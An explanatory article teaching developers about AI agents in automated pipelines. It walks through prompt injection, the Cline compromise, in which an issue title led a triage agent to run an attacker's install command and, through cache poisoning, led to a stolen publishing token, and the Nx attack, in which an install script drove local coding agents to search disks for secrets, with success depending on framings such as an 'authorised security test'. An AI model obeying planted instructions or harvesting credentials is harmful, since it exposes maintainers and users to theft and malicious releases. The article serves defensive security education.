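# Teaching developers the risks of running AI agents on untrusted input in automated pipelines

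## How text from a stranger can become a command in a pipeline

Software projects build, test and release their code with automated systems called CI/CD pipelines (short for continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment), which run whenever something changes in the project. Projects increasingly use AI agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a command shell, for pipeline jobs such as sorting bug reports, reviewing proposed changes or repairing failing tests. These jobs often require the agent to read text written by people outside the project, and a stranger can use that text to try to take control of the agent. Developers who set up such agents need to know how this happens and how to limit the harm, which involves some knowledge that security courses have taught for years and some that applies only to language models.

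### The parts of a pipeline

GitHub, a website that hosts the code of millions of software projects, offers a pipeline service called GitHub Actions. Each project lives in a repository, which holds its files and their change history. If the repository is public, anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue, which is a post with a title and a body, usually a bug report or a request. They can also open a pull request, which is a proposed change to the files that a maintainer may accept or refuse.

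A workflow is a file in the repository that defines an automated job and the event that starts it, called the trigger. In GitHub's introductory example, someone opens an issue and the job adds the appropriate label. A job consists of steps that run in order, and each step either runs a script or calls an "action", a reusable component that is often written by someone else. The job runs on a machine called the runner. Unless the project supplies its own hardware, GitHub starts a new virtual machine for every run and discards it afterwards. This removes any damage an intruder did to the machine, but the intruder keeps any data they copied from it.

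Many jobs need credentials. For instance, a job that publishes a new version of a library has to prove to the package registry that it acts for the project, and may use a publishing token to do so. Developers store such credentials as secrets. According to GitHub's documentation page *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. But GitHub also creates a token, the GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of every job, so a job has a credential even if the developer has never added a secret and the workflow file doesn't mention the token. The token gives access only to the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes, if not before.

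Most software also depends on packages that other people wrote, and a package manager such as npm, the standard one for JavaScript, downloads them. A package can include install scripts, which are code that runs during installation. For years npm ran these scripts automatically. Since version 12, which became generally available in July 2026 according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), it runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project has explicitly allowed them. The list of allowed scripts is in package.json, a file in the repository, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). A workflow that fetches a stranger's proposed version of the repository and installs packages from it would therefore use the stranger's list.

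### What an agent adds

A conventional pipeline runs fixed scripts. A script may take the text of an issue as input, but the text doesn't change the steps unless the programmer has made a mistake. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents in pipelines, contrasts this with agents that plan several steps and adapt their behaviour to whatever they read. Developers use agents because they can adapt. An agent can recognise "everything is off by one day in March" as a bug report even though it doesn't contain the word "bug".

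A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of words in which it processes text. The developer's instruction to choose a label and the stranger's issue are both in that sequence. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) points out that the model has no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data. If the issue contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may carry it out. Prompt injection is the placing of instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of its operator's.

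Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", adds in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models do not behave exactly the same way every time. A developer who sees an agent ignore one hostile issue has learned little about the next attempt.

*GitInject* lists other text that an agent reads besides issues, including pull request descriptions, comments in third-party code and web pages that the agent fetches while it works. Agent instruction files in the repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, need particular care because an agent reads them as guidance from the project. A stranger can add or change one in a pull request. If the workflow fetches the proposed version of the repository before the agent starts, the agent may load the stranger's file and give it higher priority than ordinary text.

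A maintainer also can't rely on having seen all the text in an issue. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which an author can leave in the raw text of an issue, but most agents receive the raw text. Nakibly and Babo describe the maintainer and the agent as reading different documents.

With a chatbot, a successful injection produces bad text, which the user can read and reject. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the same weakness threatens system security when an agent has tools, because the agent runs commands, edits files and sends data over the network. In one case they observed, an injected instruction told a coding assistant to find cloud credentials. The assistant began by searching the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory to make it more efficient. An attacker can therefore give an agent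 a goal and leave the details to it, without the advance knowledge of the machine that writing for a fixed script would require.

Some developers dismiss these risks because they confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means talking a model into saying something its maker has forbidden. Willison thinks this confusion does real damage because developers see the problem as an embarrassment for the vendor and conclude that it isn't theirs. Prompt injection usually harms the person who connected the model to the tools. Any course on the subject has to explain this difference early.

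### One agent, four questions

In an invented example, the maintainer of a small open-source library that converts dates between calendars writes a workflow in which an agent labels each new issue "bug", "question" or "feature request". How much harm this workflow could cause depends mostly on who can start it, what the agent reads, which tools it has, and which credentials it can reach.

In the maintainer's first version, anyone with a GitHub account can start the workflow, since opening an issue is the trigger. The agent reads the title and body of that one issue. It has no tools at all. It returns a word, and a separate job, running a fixed script, checks the word against the three permitted labels and applies it. The token that can edit labels belongs to that second job, where the agent cannot reach it. A stranger who gains complete control of the model's answer obtains one wrong label.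 (The stranger can also open hundreds of issues and run up the maintainer's bill for the model, a nuisance that needs no injection.)

The table below changes one answer at a time, either in this first version or in the row directly above.

| Change to the labelling workflow | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| None | An issue carries the wrong label |
| Only maintainers can start it | An issue that a maintainer chose to process carries the wrong label |
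| The agent can post comments | A stranger's words, or a malicious link, appear under the project's name |
| The agent can post comments and also reads the project's private vulnerability reports | Details of an unfixed flaw become public |
| The agent has a shell | A stranger's commands run on the runner and copy whatever credentials the job exposes |
| The agent has a shell, and the job holds the publishing token | A stranger releases a malicious version of the library to its users |

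Restricting who can start the workflow offers only limited protection, because the agent still reads text written by a stranger. The maintainer who starts the workflow will catch a crude attempt to instruct the agent, but may never see an instruction inside an HTML comment.

The choice of tools matters more, because a shell gives the agent many tools at once. The maintainer may want the shell only for a harmless command that applies a label, and may tell the agent in the prompt to use it for nothing else. But the model receives that instruction in the same sequence of tokens as the stranger's issue, so text in the issue may override it. A reliable limit has to be set outside the model, in the list of tools that the workflow makes available. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the tools and credentials its task needs.

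Of the four questions, the one about credentials is the hardest to answer by reading the file. A job may expose its automatic token as well as the secrets the maintainer listed, and the model's API key has to be stored somewhere too. Attackers can also reach credentials indirectly, because workflows in a repository can share a cache, a store of files that saves them from downloading the same things repeatedly. GitHub describes attackers who gain control of a minor workflow and then plant altered files in the cache for a release workflow to pick up. In June 2026, GitHub restricted this by making the cache read-only for untrusted triggers. The scenario in the last row of the table has already occurred. In February 2026, an attack that began with the title of an issue led to a compromised release of the coding assistant Cline.

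### The lethal trifecta

Willison proposed a shorter test in June 2025. It checks whether an agent has all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid this combination, because he knows of no fully reliable way to stop the model from following planted instructions.

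The labelling agent has one part of the trifecta from the start, untrusted input, because strangers write the issues. The first version has no access to private data and can communicate only by choosing one of three labels. A comment tool lets it send out text of its own, but it still has no private data to leak. If the maintainer also lets it read private vulnerability reports, perhaps to spot duplicates, the trifecta is complete. Shell access can complete it in one step, because the agent can then read the credentials on the runner and, if the runner has an ordinary internet connection, send them anywhere.

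An agent can leak data through channels that don't look like ways to send it. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including a request to load an image, and even a link that a user might click. In a public repository, the agent can simply post the data in a comment. Workflow logs could also expose secrets. GitHub automatically blanks out secrets that a job prints to its log, but doesn't guarantee it, because a value can change form before the job prints it.

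The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft, but other things can go wrong in a pipeline. An agent that reads strangers' issues and can merge changes could insert a flaw into the library without any private data leaving the project. It would pass Willison's test and still be dangerous. The four questions cover that case but take longer to answer.

### What older lessons cover

Developers were learning to distrust issue titles well before anyone put a language model in a pipeline. GitHub (2023) advised them to treat a workflow as a program that outsiders can start, and therefore to distrust any input that outsiders control. The classic mistake is shell injection. GitHub's *Script injections* explains that the service inserts a title's text into a script before the shell runs it. A title with suitable punctuation can end the string it was meant to fill, and the shell then executes the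 rest as a command. GitHub Security Lab, the company's research team, taught this with an issue-title check. KodeKloud's *GitHub Actions*, a commercial course, uses a workflow that labels new issues, with a cloud access key in the same step. The answers to the four questions are much the same for that workflow as for the labelling agent with a shell. Anyone can start it, it reads a stranger's title, and it has access to a shell and a valuable key.

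The standard fix is to pass the title to the shell as an environment variable, a named value that the shell receives when the script runs. Datadog's *Script injection*, a rule for an automated code checker, recommends this as a way to properly escape the input, which means marking it so that a program treats it purely as data. This method works because a shell has a strict grammar in which the contents of a properly quoted variable are never commands.

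A language model has no grammar that separates commands from data. The labelling agent has to understand an issue to label it, so it can also understand an order inside the issue. Putting the text in an environment variable doesn't help once the agent reads the variable. Quoting the text, or warning the agent to ignore instructions in the quoted part, may make it less likely to obey. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, the equivalent flaw in databases. Database programmers can send a command and its data separately, but a model receives both together. Willison is also sceptical of products that claim to filter out, say, 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. In this pipeline, an attacker whose first issue is blocked can open another.

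Escaping matters again when a later step uses the agent's output. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, distinguishes attacks in which a stranger's text reaches the agent's prompt from attacks in which the stranger's influence passes through the agent's output into a later script. If the maintainer of the date library pastes the agent's answer straight into a shell command, the workflow is again vulnerable to shell injection. The output of an agent that has read untrusted text is itself untrusted, and developers can handle it as they would any other untrusted input. Attackers also still target workflow shells directly. While searching GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI agents, Nakibly and Babo set aside 30 payloads meant for workflow shells with no agent involved.

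A second established lesson is not to run outsiders' code in a privileged job. In what GitHub calls a "pwn request", a workflow starts on a pull request from a fork, which is an outsider's own copy of the repository, and runs code from that copy with access to the project's credentials. The rule still holds, but it is too narrow for agents, because a stranger's instruction file can direct an agent that has a shell even if the file contains no code. The developer has to consider both whose code the job will run and whose files the agent will read as guidance.

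An agent that installs packages to run a test faces much the same danger from malicious install scripts as a person who does so. According to GitHub, attackers favour these scripts because they can steal credentials during installation, without waiting for anyone to run the package. In August 2025, attackers also used install-time code in the build tool Nx to give instructions to AI agents.

### Nobody at the keyboard

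A developer who uses an agent in a code editor usually has one more safeguard, because the editor can ask for permission before the agent runs a command. Answering that request is called action approval, and it is a different task from reviewing the code an agent has written. How much it protects people is uncertain, partly because they often switch it off. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumed that they do, and tested two editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with automatic execution enabled. Planted instructions led the agents to run the attacker's commands in 41% to 84% of attempts, depending on the set-up. Those figures come from the models of mid-2025 and are a poor guide to today's rate, but the configuration is still relevant because an unattended pipeline works the same way. When a new issue starts a job at three in the morning, the agent runs commands without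 asking because nobody is there to answer.

The nearest substitute is a GitHub setting that lets a project require a named reviewer's approval before a job can use certain secrets. This works for releases, but it would defeat the purpose of a labelling agent, because a maintainer who has to approve every run could choose the label themselves instead. The reviewer also approves the job's access to the secrets before the agent starts, so they never see the individual commands.

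The developer therefore makes the safety decision once, when writing the workflow file, and it applies to every issue opened afterwards. Any change to the file means the decision has to be made again, even if the developer doesn't notice. For example, if the maintainer of the date library later adds one line that gives the labelling job the publishing token, the agent's prompt and its behaviour on honest issues stay the same.

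## Cline, February 2026: from an issue title to a compromised release

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that developers install in an editor such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code) or run from a terminal. On 17 February 2026, someone used a compromised publishing token to release an unauthorised version of the terminal program. They had probably obtained the token through an AI agent in Cline's own pipeline. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, published *Clinejection* (2026) on 9 February and added to it later. Saoud Rizwan of Cline gave the company's account in *Post-mortem* (2026) on 24 February. The two accounts agree on nearly all the technical details.

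### An issue responder with a shell

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that triaged new issues, doing the first round of sorting and replying. It used an Anthropic component that runs the company's model, Claude, inside a GitHub workflow. The prompt described Claude as the repository's first responder and included the issue's number, title and author. One setting let any GitHub user start the agent. Another gave the agent a shell and tools for writing files and fetching web pages.

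The answers to the first three questions were therefore poor. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow, and the agent read whatever they typed in the issue title and could run any command on the runner. The answer to the fourth looked much better. According to Rizwan, the job's automatic token could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change the code. The only other credential the job exposed directly was the API key for Claude. Since the publishing tokens belonged to a different workflow, a maintainer who checked the file might reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was a stolen API key and some embarrassing comments.

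Cline's set-up was not unusual. *GitInject* tested an issue-triage workflow with the same two settings. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* describes a workflow in GitHub's official template repository that puts an issue's title and body into a prompt and pastes the model's answer into a shell command. Developers who learn by copying examples could easily adopt this practice, although Khan points out that Aikido Security's public PromptPwnd research had described the same misconfiguration.

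### From the title to a command

In Khan's test, the issue title resembled a note about a technical fault. It contained an instruction for Claude to install a helper package and then continue the triage. The package had an install script, so npm ran the attacker's code during installation, before Claude could inspect it. The install command was ordinary, since developers and agents often install packages.

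The package's address named Cline's own repository, which made the package look trustworthy. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that when someone saves a change in their own fork, GitHub also makes it available through the original repository's address, even if they later delete the fork. An outsider can therefore put code behind the project's address, and a careful reviewer who checks the project's name there can't tell who wrote the code.

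The stricter rule on install scripts in npm 12 would probably stop this trick, but an attacker who can direct an agent with shell access can tell it to run a different command.

### How the cache connected two workflows

Code running in the triage job could not directly access the publishing tokens. The way to reach them was cache poisoning, which means planting altered files in a cache so that a later job loads them as genuine.

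A workflow saves files in the cache under a name called a key. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published a test version of the product, saved its packages under a key built from the runner's operating system and a hash of the file that lists the exact package versions. If the cache held an entry with that key, the workflow loaded it without checking which job had saved it.

GitHub gave all workflows that ran on a project's default branch, its main line of code, access to the same cache. Both the triage workflow and the nightly release workflow ran there. Khan and Rizwan both explain that a workflow could read and write the shared cache even if its file never mentioned caching. The danger therefore didn't depend on the two workflows using the same key for their packages, as Willison (2026) describes them doing.

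A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job didn't have permission to delete one. However, GitHub discards old entries when a repository's cache exceeds its size limit, normally 10 GB. An intruder could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine entry, then save an altered one under the same key.

This had recently become easier. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced that GitHub would check cache sizes every hour instead of every 24 hours, starting in November 2025. Khan and Rizwan, however, both describe the removal as immediate once the cache passes the limit. Khan says the change let an attacker complete the replacement within minutes, during a single run. GitHub's new rule could therefore make a workflow that nobody at Cline had edited less safe.

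According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), the read-only rule introduced in June 2026 applies to workflows on the default branch that non-collaborators can trigger. Opening an issue is one such trigger, and GitHub doesn't list it among those that keep write access, so a copy of Cline's triage workflow should no longer be able to plant files for the release job. Developers who use another pipeline service would need to check what its cache allows.

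Cline's maintainers could have read about the technique before they added the agent. Khan had written about cache poisoning on GitHub in May 2024 and published a tool demonstrating it in December. But the maintainers would have needed to know that the technique existed, because reading the two workflow files wouldn't have revealed the connection. The question about credentials has to cover the agent's job and every job that shares a cache with it.

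### Why the nightly tokens were enough

The nightly release ran at about 2 a.m. UTC. It restored the saved packages and then published to the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, another marketplace for editor extensions. A similar workflow published the terminal program to npm. Any attacker's code in the saved packages would run in a job that had access to the publishing tokens.

Cline had taken more care with its production releases. The production workflow didn't load anything from the cache, according to Khan, and Cline told him that a maintainer had to approve those releases. Neither precaution helped, because the nightly tokens could publish production versions too. On both marketplaces, a publisher's token works for all its extensions, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. An npm token can be limited to a single package, but Cline used the same package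 for both kinds of release. Anyone with a token could also upload a version from their own computer, bypassing the approval step in Cline's workflow.

Giving the nightly job its own secrets would have achieved nothing unless those secrets had narrower permissions, even though the separation would have looked sensible. To see this, a developer needed to know how three separate services limit their tokens.

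### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and emailed Cline's security address the same day. Another researcher tried to help by asking the team on Discord, and Khan then wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January. He messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the security address again on 7 February, but the only response he received to any of these attempts was a ticket number.

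He published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began rotating its credentials (revoking the old ones and issuing replacements). Rizwan confirms that nobody at Cline had dealt with the report until then. The speed of the repair suggests that technical difficulty didn't cause the delay.

On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He passed this on to the company. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old publishing tokens. It had also checked every release since 21 December, including 41 versions on npm, and found none that it hadn't authorised. It concluded that users didn't need to do anything.

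The statement about the tokens was wrong. During the rotation on 9 February, Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. According to Rizwan, the team had checked the rotation using npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the kind that had been exposed.

### What version 2.3.0 did

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's terminal program. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, so the unauthorised version was the latest for about eight hours.

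Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts downloads at about 4,000. His company, StepSecurity, monitors npm and flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The figure is plausible. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads for the month up to that day, or roughly 4,600 in an average eight hours. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer people may have been affected.

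The new version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added install script that put OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a small but noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

Security companies disagreed about how dangerous this was. Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with broad access to the machine, which could give an attacker a lasting foothold. Plate found that the script neither installed nor started that background service, and thought the episode was more like a prank than a serious attack. Plate's reading fits the script better, because the script contained only a command to install the package. The attacker chose a mild payload, however, and could have used the same token to publish a program that stole users' credentials.

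The official advisory rated the incident low severity. Michael Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, objected that a breach of this kind is as serious as any. The rating reasonably describes the damage to users, but it is a poor guide to how urgently another project with the same configuration should act.

### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the first part of the chain. He copied the repository, used his own API key, and found that Claude ran the planted install command in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files and his experience with cache poisoning in other projects. He says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

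The evidence about the attacker is less direct. Bargury used an AI tool to search public archives of GitHub activity. He found that on 28 January an unknown account had opened an issue in Cline's real repository with a planted instruction in the title. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The planted instruction closely followed the wording of Khan's tests, which anyone could see because his copy of the repository was public. In an update quoted in *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan says that someone else found his demonstration there and used it to attack Cline and obtain the credentials.

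Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly releases failed when a clean-up step stopped without producing any output. Khan recognises this as a trace of his own cache-poisoning tool. The failures fit the attack chain he had predicted, but they don't prove every step of it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the token, and Rizwan describes the cache steps only as something an attacker could have done.

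The attacker's identity and motive are also uncertain. Bargury believes the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws to earn rewards. The account had targeted a test repository at another company the day before, and the payload in Cline's package was harmless. Bargury may be right, but installing software on thousands of strangers' machines goes well beyond demonstrating a flaw to the company responsible.

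Khan's article did not make the attack possible, although Snyk's statement that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the article could suggest that it did. The attacker had opened the planted issue 12 days before the article appeared, and Cline removed the workflow on the day of publication. When the attacker opened the issue, Cline had already had Khan's private report for 27 days, and removing the workflow during that time would have prevented this attack. Khan's public test copy does appear to have given the attacker the method, so researchers also need to consider where they test.

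### One change at each step

The table follows the chain that Khan described and Cline's failed token rotation. Most of the changes would each have been enough to prevent the release of 17 February.

| Step | What made it possible | Change that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger starts the agent | A setting that admitted every GitHub user | Admit only people with write access to the repository |
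| The agent follows the title | The model can't reliably separate instructions from data | None that is reliable |
| The attacker's code runs on the runner | The agent had a shell | Give the agent only file reading and the few issue commands it needs |
| Altered files enter the release job | Both jobs used a shared cache | Make release jobs download their packages afresh |
| The nightly token can publish a production version | Both releases used one package | Use a separate package and token for nightly releases |
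| The token still works on 17 February | Cline had deleted the wrong one | Confirm that npm rejects the exposed token |

For the second step, Snyk also recommends never inserting issue titles directly into a prompt. But a triage agent has to read the issue. If Cline had left the title out of the prompt and let the agent fetch it with a tool, the same words would still have reached the model.

Removing the shell was probably the best choice. It would have stopped this attack before it reached the cache, and an agent that sorts issues has little need for a shell. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user a shell. Cline has since deleted the triage workflows and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only. Restricting who could start the agent would also have stopped this attacker, an outsider.

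The change to the release job would have added a few minutes to each nightly build. Khan recommends it for any workflow that holds publishing credentials, whether or not the project uses AI, and Cline adopted it on 9 February.

Cline could also have avoided keeping a publishing token at all. With trusted publishing, npm accepts releases from a specified workflow, which authenticates with a short-lived credential. Plate concludes from the package's public records that Cline had already enabled this but had not disabled publishing with older, long-lived tokens. Had Cline disabled it, an intruder in the nightly job might still have been able to publish from inside that job, but couldn't have kept a token and used it two weeks later.

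Trusted publishing also leaves a record of where a package came from. Version 2.3.0 had no such record, and StepSecurity's monitoring detected that it was missing. Plate thinks developers can check for these records in packages they choose themselves, but need the package manager's help to check the hundreds or thousands of dependencies that those packages bring in.

### Handling reports and replacing tokens

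A course on prompt injection would have helped Cline's maintainers with the first half of the attack chain. To avoid the rest, they also needed to know how GitHub shares caches and how registries limit tokens, and to have practice in responding to a security report. Training for anyone who connects an agent to a release pipeline should cover incident response as a separate subject.

The first skill is handling a security report. Cline had published a security address and enabled private reporting on GitHub, but no one acted on what Khan sent. A team has to name someone to read these messages and a backup, and agree on how soon they will reply. Rizwan says Cline is setting up a formal process with deadlines and active monitoring of both channels. Maintainers also need to know that they can switch off a suspect workflow before they understand the whole report. Doing so would have left Cline's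 maintainers with less help sorting issues.

Replacing tokens takes more practice than it seems to. Developers have to list every credential that the compromised job could reach, directly or through another job, and know where to revoke each one. Then they have to test that the old credential no longer works, because a management page covers only certain kinds of token and an empty list there doesn't prove that the credential was revoked. Cline's new procedure requires staff to match the token's fingerprint to confirm they revoked the right one, and to test that the revocation worked.

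An instructor could turn this into a short exercise. Learners would receive a practice package with several publishing tokens, one of which doesn't appear on the organisation's page. To pass, they would have to show that the registry now rejects the leaked token. Someone who deletes a token and reports that the page is empty would fail, as Cline did.

Learners should also practise deciding what the evidence allows them to conclude. Cline's audit of its releases was careful and, as far as anyone knows, correct. But it could only show that nobody had yet published an unauthorised version, not whether someone had copied a token and was waiting to use it. The failed nightly releases and the anonymous email that Khan forwarded on 10 February suggested that someone had. The email gave Cline a specific claim to test, a week before the attacker used the token. Cline later told Khan that it should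 have investigated his warnings more carefully instead of treating the rotation as complete.

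## Nx, August 2025: install-time code that gave orders to AI agents

Nx is an open-source tool that developers use to build and test large projects, mostly in JavaScript. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the company's post-mortem, reports about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker began publishing malicious versions of Nx on npm. Each had an install script that stole credentials from the machine and ordered any AI agents it found there to look for more files worth stealing. The attacker broke in without an agent and used agents only on the victims' machines, whereas the attacker who targeted Cline six months later probably got in through one.

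In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) counted 19 malicious versions across eight packages, all published within about two hours. npm removed the malicious versions of the main package about four hours after the first one appeared.

### How the attacker got the publishing token

Published accounts of the break-in disagree. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* attributes it to a maintainer's compromised token. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, first says a token leak compromised a maintainer's npm account, but later gives a different cause. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) dates the insertion of the malicious code to 24 August, two days before any malicious version existed. Some of this confusion probably comes from Nx's first statement, preserved in Miggo's *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c* and made when the team knew only that someone had probably compromised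 an npm token.

Nx later completed its advisory, and CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440* (2025) reproduces the full text. The attacker stole the token from Nx's pipeline, starting with the title of a pull request. Kaspersky's wording suggests that a person lost the credential, but a workflow leaked it. The wording isn't exactly wrong, since the token belonged to someone on the team.

On 21 August, the Nx team merged a workflow that checked whether pull request titles followed the project's format. It pasted the title into a shell script, which made shell injection possible. It also used the pull_request_target trigger, which runs a job with the project's permissions even when the pull request comes from an outsider. Someone pointed out the flaw on X that evening. The team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour.

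However, older branches still contained the vulnerable file, and a pull request to one of them could trigger it. On 24 August the attacker opened such a pull request with commands in its title. The commands ran with an automatically generated token that could write to the repository. They used it to start the publishing workflow with an altered script that sent the npm token to an outside address.

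The Nx team had understood that a stranger could run commands in the title-checking job, but they hadn't seen how this endangered any secrets, since the job had none. Cline's triage workflow looked harmless for a similar reason. It was connected to the publishing job through a shared cache, while Nx's title-checking job was connected through the automatic token.

Strumpflohner adds that the token had write access only because the repository still used an old default. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but didn't change existing ones. A developer who learned the current default from a course could easily assume that an older project has it too.

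### What the install script did

The script skipped Windows machines. On macOS and Linux, according to Kurmi, it collected environment variables and npm's configuration file, which can contain tokens. It also ran GitHub's command-line tool to print the user's login token. It used that token to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload what it had found, so the attacker didn't need a server. Anyone else who noticed the repository could download the data. The script also added a shutdown command to the files that a terminal runs when it opens.

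The script checked whether the machine had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, which are AI agents that developers run from a terminal. It started each one it found with the option that switches off approval requests, and prompted it to search the disk for files such as cryptocurrency wallets, keys and configuration files and write their locations to a list. The script could then upload the listed files.

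The script started the agent under the developer's account, and the agent received the prompt as if the developer had typed it, so this was not prompt injection. Separating trusted from untrusted text would not have helped. Action approval didn't help either, because a program that can start an agent can also choose the agent's settings.

Many victims hadn't chosen to install anything. Nx Console, the company's extension for VS Code, checked the current version number by installing the newest release of Nx. Anyone who opened the editor with this extension during those four hours could run the malicious script, even if none of their projects used Nx. The advisory in CIRCL lists other programs, including AI agents, that install packages without a person choosing to. The install command also started the script in a pipeline when Kurmi installed one of the malicious versions in a GitHub Actions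 workflow.

### How often the agents complied

Two security companies examined the data the script uploaded. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* covers more than a thousand cases and finds that about half of the victims had at least one of the three agents, most often Claude. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) puts the share at 33%, possibly because the companies counted installed agents differently. Both samples leave out machines from which the script couldn't upload anything, such as those without a GitHub login, so neither figure is a good estimate for developers in general.

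The results for the AI search are closer together. GitGuardian found that the agents had written the requested list on 95 of 366 targeted machines, or 26%. Wiz puts successful theft through the agents at under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian credits many of the failures to agents that refused, and some did say that the request looked like credential harvesting. Wiz's breakdown shows that refusal was only part of the explanation:

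- Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests.
- Default limits on which directories Gemini may use stopped almost a quarter of its searches.
- Some agents had no credit left, lacked working credentials or first needed a person to confirm the option that switches off approvals.
- In many cases the agent searched only Nx's own directory and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

The attacker also kept changing the prompt. McCarty analysed 11 of the 19 malicious versions, found four different prompts, and tried each on a Mac with approvals switched off. The table gives the publication time of the first version he found with each prompt, and his estimate of how often that prompt worked.

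| Published (UTC) | How the prompt presented the task | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:31 | A search for cryptocurrency wallets and keys | 100% | 0% |
| 23:54 | An authorised security test | 50% | 100% |
| 00:17 | An ordinary file search | 0% | 20% |
| 00:37 | A search for configuration files on Linux | 50% | 50% |

These percentages are rough, since the 20% represents two successes in ten attempts and one of the 50% figures seems to rest on two in five. They still show that refusals depended heavily on wording. Claude never accepted the request that named wallets and keys, but when the attacker described a similar search as an authorised test, Claude produced a list of 181,071 files. Wiz reports that mentioning penetration testing led to refusals on victims' machines, so this framing didn't always work. McCarty thinks the attacker was testing the prompts on real victims, because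 the third prompt failed so often that a short trial would have exposed the problem.

Refusals aren't reliable protection, because the models have changed since 2025 and an attacker can test new wording against them before publishing anything. The directory limits are a better safeguard because they don't depend on the model recognising a bad request, although McCarty points out that they would still have left any credentials in the victim's open project exposed.

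### Ordinary theft did most of the damage

The AI search contributed little. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files that the agents had helped to steal, and no sign that the attacker obtained any cryptocurrency this way. Wiz counted more than 2,000 verified secrets in the whole leak. GitGuardian counted 2,349, about half of which were still valid when it checked. On either count, the agents supplied less than a tenth of the usable secrets. The rest came from a few fixed commands that would have worked on a machine without AI.

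Attackers did the most harm with the stolen GitHub tokens. GitHub hid the repositories containing the stolen data on the morning of 27 August, but according to Wiz almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked a day later. On 28 August, attackers began using them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 6,700 of these repositories, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 82,901 further secrets in them. Hiding a leaked token doesn't revoke it, and many victims probably didn't know their tokens had leaked. Wiz notified more than 50 large organisations, and most had not heard from anyone else that the attack had affected them.

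Google Cloud describes what happened at one company, a client of its incident response firm Mandiant. An employee opened a code editor with Nx Console, which triggered the malicious install script. The script stole the employee's GitHub token and tried to use the AI agent on the machine to look for files. Two days later, an intruder began using the token to explore the company's GitHub account and found the credentials of a service account, which is an account for automated jobs.

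The company's pipeline deployed software to Amazon's cloud, which accepted jobs from GitHub without a stored password. This is normally sound because there is no long-lived key to steal. But the role those jobs used could create other roles, so the intruder created one with full administrator rights, less than 72 hours after the editor was opened. The intruder then copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public.

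Google Cloud recommends keeping tokens in an encrypted store so that an AI-assisted search can't find them in a plain file. That is sensible, but it alone wouldn't have protected this kind of token, because the script could run GitHub's own tool to print it. A token with access to fewer repositories and an early expiry date would have limited the damage after the theft, as would a deployment role that couldn't create administrators.

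### When the agent runs the hostile code

In the Nx attack, an install script started an agent. An agent can also run someone else's code while installing or setting up a project. Researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, demonstrated this in June 2026.

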